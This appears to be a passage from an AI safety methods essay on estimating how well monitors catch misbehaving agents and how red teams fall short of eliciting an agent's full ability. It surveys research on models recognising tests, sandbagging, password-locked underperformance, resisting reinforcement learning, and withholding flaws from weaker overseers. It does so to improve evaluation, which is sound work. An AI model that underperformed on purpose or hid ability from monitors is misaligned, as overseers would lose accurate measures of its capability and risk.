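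Stronger models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families. Because the models were asked, these scores don't show whether models act on what they recognise. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they meant to underperform on coding tasks and then produced correct code. Holding back while following a red team's instructions is a further step, and it is again conjecture that stronger models do this more.

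Refusals can also make a red team understate the agent's ability, because METR's percent uncaught counts them as failures. A catch rate leaves refusals out, but it doesn't show how well the agent would have done at the tasks it refuses.

An incomplete search for failures tends to make a model look safer than it is. Canale proves that an audit that uncovers only some hidden failures, and reports no false ones, never makes a model look less aligned than it is. Canale also cites older evidence that chatbots trained on human feedback became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The larger models may have been safer, or the red teams may have been less able to draw out their failures, and we can't tell which from the number of failures found.

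### What elicitation experiments have recovered

Researchers can't measure a shortfall without knowing what the model could have done, so they hide a known ability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

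On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. One set of multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one group of problems also unlocked ability on others. When the researchers had no good examples but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still often worked. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later comparison, *The Elicitation Game* (2025), found that fine-tuning generally recovered more ability from such models than prompting or training against refusals did.

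*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial version of the exercise, run by AISI and its partners. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password, and a second team had to find those two. After 160 hours studying the models through prompts, transcripts and internal activity, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. Prompting misled it badly because prompts often raised the scores of honest models as much as those of the underperformers.

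Training worked much better. Many rounds of training on a single correct example brought both underperforming models up to at least their full ability. But training also raised the scores of some honest models, in one case by 10 percentage points, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been underperforming. One underperforming model gained about 35 points on hacking tasks, although the password unlocked only 13, so training had evidently added new ability as well as revealing hidden ability.

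Jang and colleagues made models that resisted reinforcement learning on selected biology and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful behaviour when a model produces it, and these models had learned to avoid producing it. Fine-tuning on examples of ordinary work quickly restored their ability to do the tasks. A red team that used only reinforcement learning would have concluded that the models lacked this ability.

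*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the method. The paper's models look for security flaws in code and withhold the ones that a weaker overseer would probably miss. The table gives the results for one password-locked model on these harder flaws.

| Method | Share of harder flaws reported |
|---|---|
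| Plain request | 0.7% |
| Request with one solved example | 13.7% |
| Brief training on unrelated conversations | 31.4% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by a weaker model | 39.2% |
| Very brief training on a weaker model's answers | 61.4% |
| Original model without the lock, plain request | 71.2% |

Even the best method left about 10 points unrecovered. When applied to the original model, the training methods cut its score from 71% to between 24% and 32%, so a red team that relies on such training may weaken the agent whose full ability it is trying to elicit. Finke and colleagues also built a model to resist elicitation, and it reported less than 8% of the harder flaws under every method at the standard dose.

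All these models had an artificial lock, and Taylor and colleagues caution that it may be easier to remove than underperformance a model develops on its own. The experiments also tested models on answering questions, whereas a red team needs an agent to act capably over a long task. Still, they show that a low score after prompting is weak evidence of what a model could do.

### Raising the red team's budget in steps

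The first remedy is to measure the catch rate repeatedly while increasing the red team's budget, which includes people's time, computing, training and the number of approaches it can try. If the catch rate is still falling when the budget runs out, the last measurement is only an upper limit on the true catch rate.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how scores on ordinary benchmarks rose as models used more tokens. They allowed from 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. On 12 FrontierMath problems, going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks that testers already run with high token limits, almost doubling the limit added 0.3 points.

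They also propose a rule for when a curve has levelled off. Let *y*(*T*) be the score at the largest budget and *y*(*T*/2) the score at half of it. The remaining growth is

(*y*(*T*) − *y*(*T*/2)) / log10(2),

in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and they call anything below 1 weak. By this rule, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. An earlier AISI study of longer simulated attacks, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also saw no plateau.

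Suppose a red team doubles its budget three times and the monitor's catch rate falls from 78% to 70%, 66% and then 65%. The last fall, 1 point for a doubling, is equivalent to 3.3 points per tenfold increase in budget, which is too much to count as level under the rule, even though the curve looks flat. Sampling error makes the judgement harder. With 1,000 successful misconduct runs at each of the last two steps, and ignoring error in the threshold, the 95% interval for the last fall runs from −3 to 5 points. Narrowing that to 1 point either way would take about 17,500 runs per step. The tester should therefore publish the interval instead of just stating that the curve has levelled off.

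Picking the best approach creates a bias in the other direction. If ten approaches all have a true catch rate of 65%, and the team tries each in 100 runs, the lowest observed rate will average about 58%. The team should choose its approach on one set of runs and measure the catch rate on new ones.

A company can save money by testing once at the largest budget and calculating the results for smaller budgets afterwards. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for security agents, replaying each finished run with a lower spending limit to see whether the agent would still have succeeded. The results for different budgets then come from the same run, so luck affects them equally. A red team can do something similar by recording when it develops each approach, then calculating what the catch rate would have been if the team had stopped earlier.

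The tester also needs to record how much of the token budget the agent used. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had 5 million tokens per run, but 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One of those agents had mistaken a file with millions of entries for one with 49, and it stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Doubling its budget would not have improved its result, so it would have looked as if the agent had reached the limit of its ability.

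A flat curve may show only that this red team ran out of ideas. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) gives an example from one model on 15 hard coding tasks. Generating many answers and keeping the best solved 80% of the tasks with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, which looks like a plateau. Letting the model revise its work after feedback solved only about 60% with 1,000 tokens, but more than 90% with 5,000 and at least 97.8% with 20,000, so the plateau was a limit of the first method, not of the model.

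Curves can also look flat and then rise, so a tester who stops one step too early can wrongly conclude that they have levelled off. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3% with a low reasoning budget, 34.2% with a medium one and 55.9% with a high one. Finke and colleagues trained their most resistant model on unrelated conversations, and it reported at most 14% of the harder flaws at up to six times the standard dose, but 40% at eight times.

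Some plateaus are probably real. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on a set of hacking tasks. A plateau is therefore evidence that more of the same effort won't help, but the tester needs other evidence to determine whether a different kind of effort would.

### Equal effort and a second team

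Red teams work hardest on the newest agent because that is the one the company worries about. This can make the fitted line too steep. Suppose the true line is 2.19 − 1.58 × gap. The red team has a shortfall of 0.3 at a gap of 0, where it used last year's prompts, and none at a gap of 1, where it worked for months. It would measure 93% and 65%, and a line through those two points predicts 19% at a gap of 2, when the true figure is 28%. Giving old agents the same red-teaming budget as new ones removes this distortion.

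Even with equal budgets, red teams can fall further short of some agents' ability than others'. In *Claw-Eval*, varying the reasoning budget across the same three levels changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by 23.6 points and GPT-5.4's by less than 4. On FrontierMath, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. The same budget would therefore bring an old agent close to its limit but leave a new one well short, which flattens the curve. The tester should start with equal budgets, compare how fast the catch rate is still falling for each agent, and continue red teaming with the agents for which it is falling fastest.

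A second red team, working separately, tests whether the first team's plateau reflected the team's limits or the agent's. The teams should differ in method as well as in staff, because prompting failed where training succeeded in Taylor and colleagues' game, and reinforcement learning failed where examples succeeded in Jang and colleagues' experiment. If the second team gets a clearly lower catch rate on fresh runs, the first team's catch rate was too high, and the difference is a minimum estimate of how far the first team fell short.

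The overlap between the two teams' findings can also be used to estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 distinct weaknesses in the monitor and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's list, which suggests that it found about half of all the weaknesses. Its 10 findings therefore imply a total of about 20, of which the two teams together found 16. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

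The company can also test the red team by giving it a password-locked agent whose full ability the company has already measured, and seeing how much of that ability the team recovers. If the team regularly recovers only 70% of the hidden ability, the company can estimate the shortfall on that kind of agent at 30%. The real shortfall may be larger because, as Taylor and colleagues argue, an artificial lock may be easier to remove.

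### Eliciting the monitor

Monitors can underperform as well, and METR says that its own could have had better prompts. A monitor's shortfall pushes the catch rate down, so it biases the curve the opposite way from the agent's:

effective gap = gap − agent's shortfall + monitor's shortfall.

If both errors are 0.3 units, they cancel, but nothing makes them equal, so a tester who leaves both models as they are can't count on this. In METR's data, the transcripts that were too long for the weakest monitors make the curve too steep, while the agents' shortfall may make it too flat. Together, these errors could produce what looks like a straight line but has the wrong slope.

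Evaluators should test the monitor with the prompt, tools and thinking time that the company will give it in use, because the aim is to predict how that system performs. If the company will deploy a poorly prompted monitor, its poor catch rate is the correct result to report. But evaluators should test the agent at its best, because the company doesn't control how hard a misbehaving agent would try.

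Tuning the monitor on a red team's runs may fit it to that team's habits, which would raise its catch rate on those runs without making it better at catching other misconduct. To detect this, the company can tune the monitor on one team's runs and measure it on another's.

### Adding a stated margin

Some shortfall will remain after all this, and the company has to decide how much to allow for. It is better to correct the line itself, with one allowance for the intercept and another for the slope, than to deduct a flat amount, such as 10 points, from the catch rate. In the example with a growing shortfall, the error is zero at a gap of zero and 17 points at a gap of 1, so no flat deduction would fit both.

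The earlier measurements can supply both. In the budget-step example, the last doubling could have hidden a fall of up to 5 points, from 65% to 60%, which is 0.21 logits. For the slope, the company might assume a shortfall of 30% of the gap, a little below the 38% implied by AISI's hacking tasks. The line then becomes

logit(catch rate) = 1.98 − 2.26 × gap.

The corrected line reaches the required 80% at a gap of 0.26 instead of 0.51, so the company would replace its monitor after five months instead of ten. Both allowances are judgements. The first covers one more doubling of the same team's effort, and the second uses a figure from a different kind of task. The company should publish both the measured and corrected lines so that readers who disagree with the allowances can substitute their own.

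Some would call this too pessimistic, because a fully elicited agent shows what a model can be made to do, and real agents may never try as hard unprompted. Training can add to the overestimate by giving the model new ability, as it did for the model that gained 35 points when its password unlocked only 13. Feedback can also add to it: when McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each answer was right, repeated attempts at a set of expert-level questions added 25 points, compared with 9 without that feedback. A red team that sees the monitor's score after every attempt has an advantage that a deployed agent would usually lack.

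These are good reasons to match the red team's conditions to the agent's. The red team should have the tools and information the agent would have in use, and the report should state any extra training or feedback the team received. These reasons are weaker support for using the unprompted catch rate. How often an agent would misbehave and how well it would hide are separate quantities, and a degradation curve estimates only the second. A company that believes its agents seldom misbehave can multiply the two, but it needs separate evidence of how often they misbehave. If it relies on that belief to justify measuring the catch rate on an agent that makes little effort to hide, it will have no warning when a later agent tries harder.
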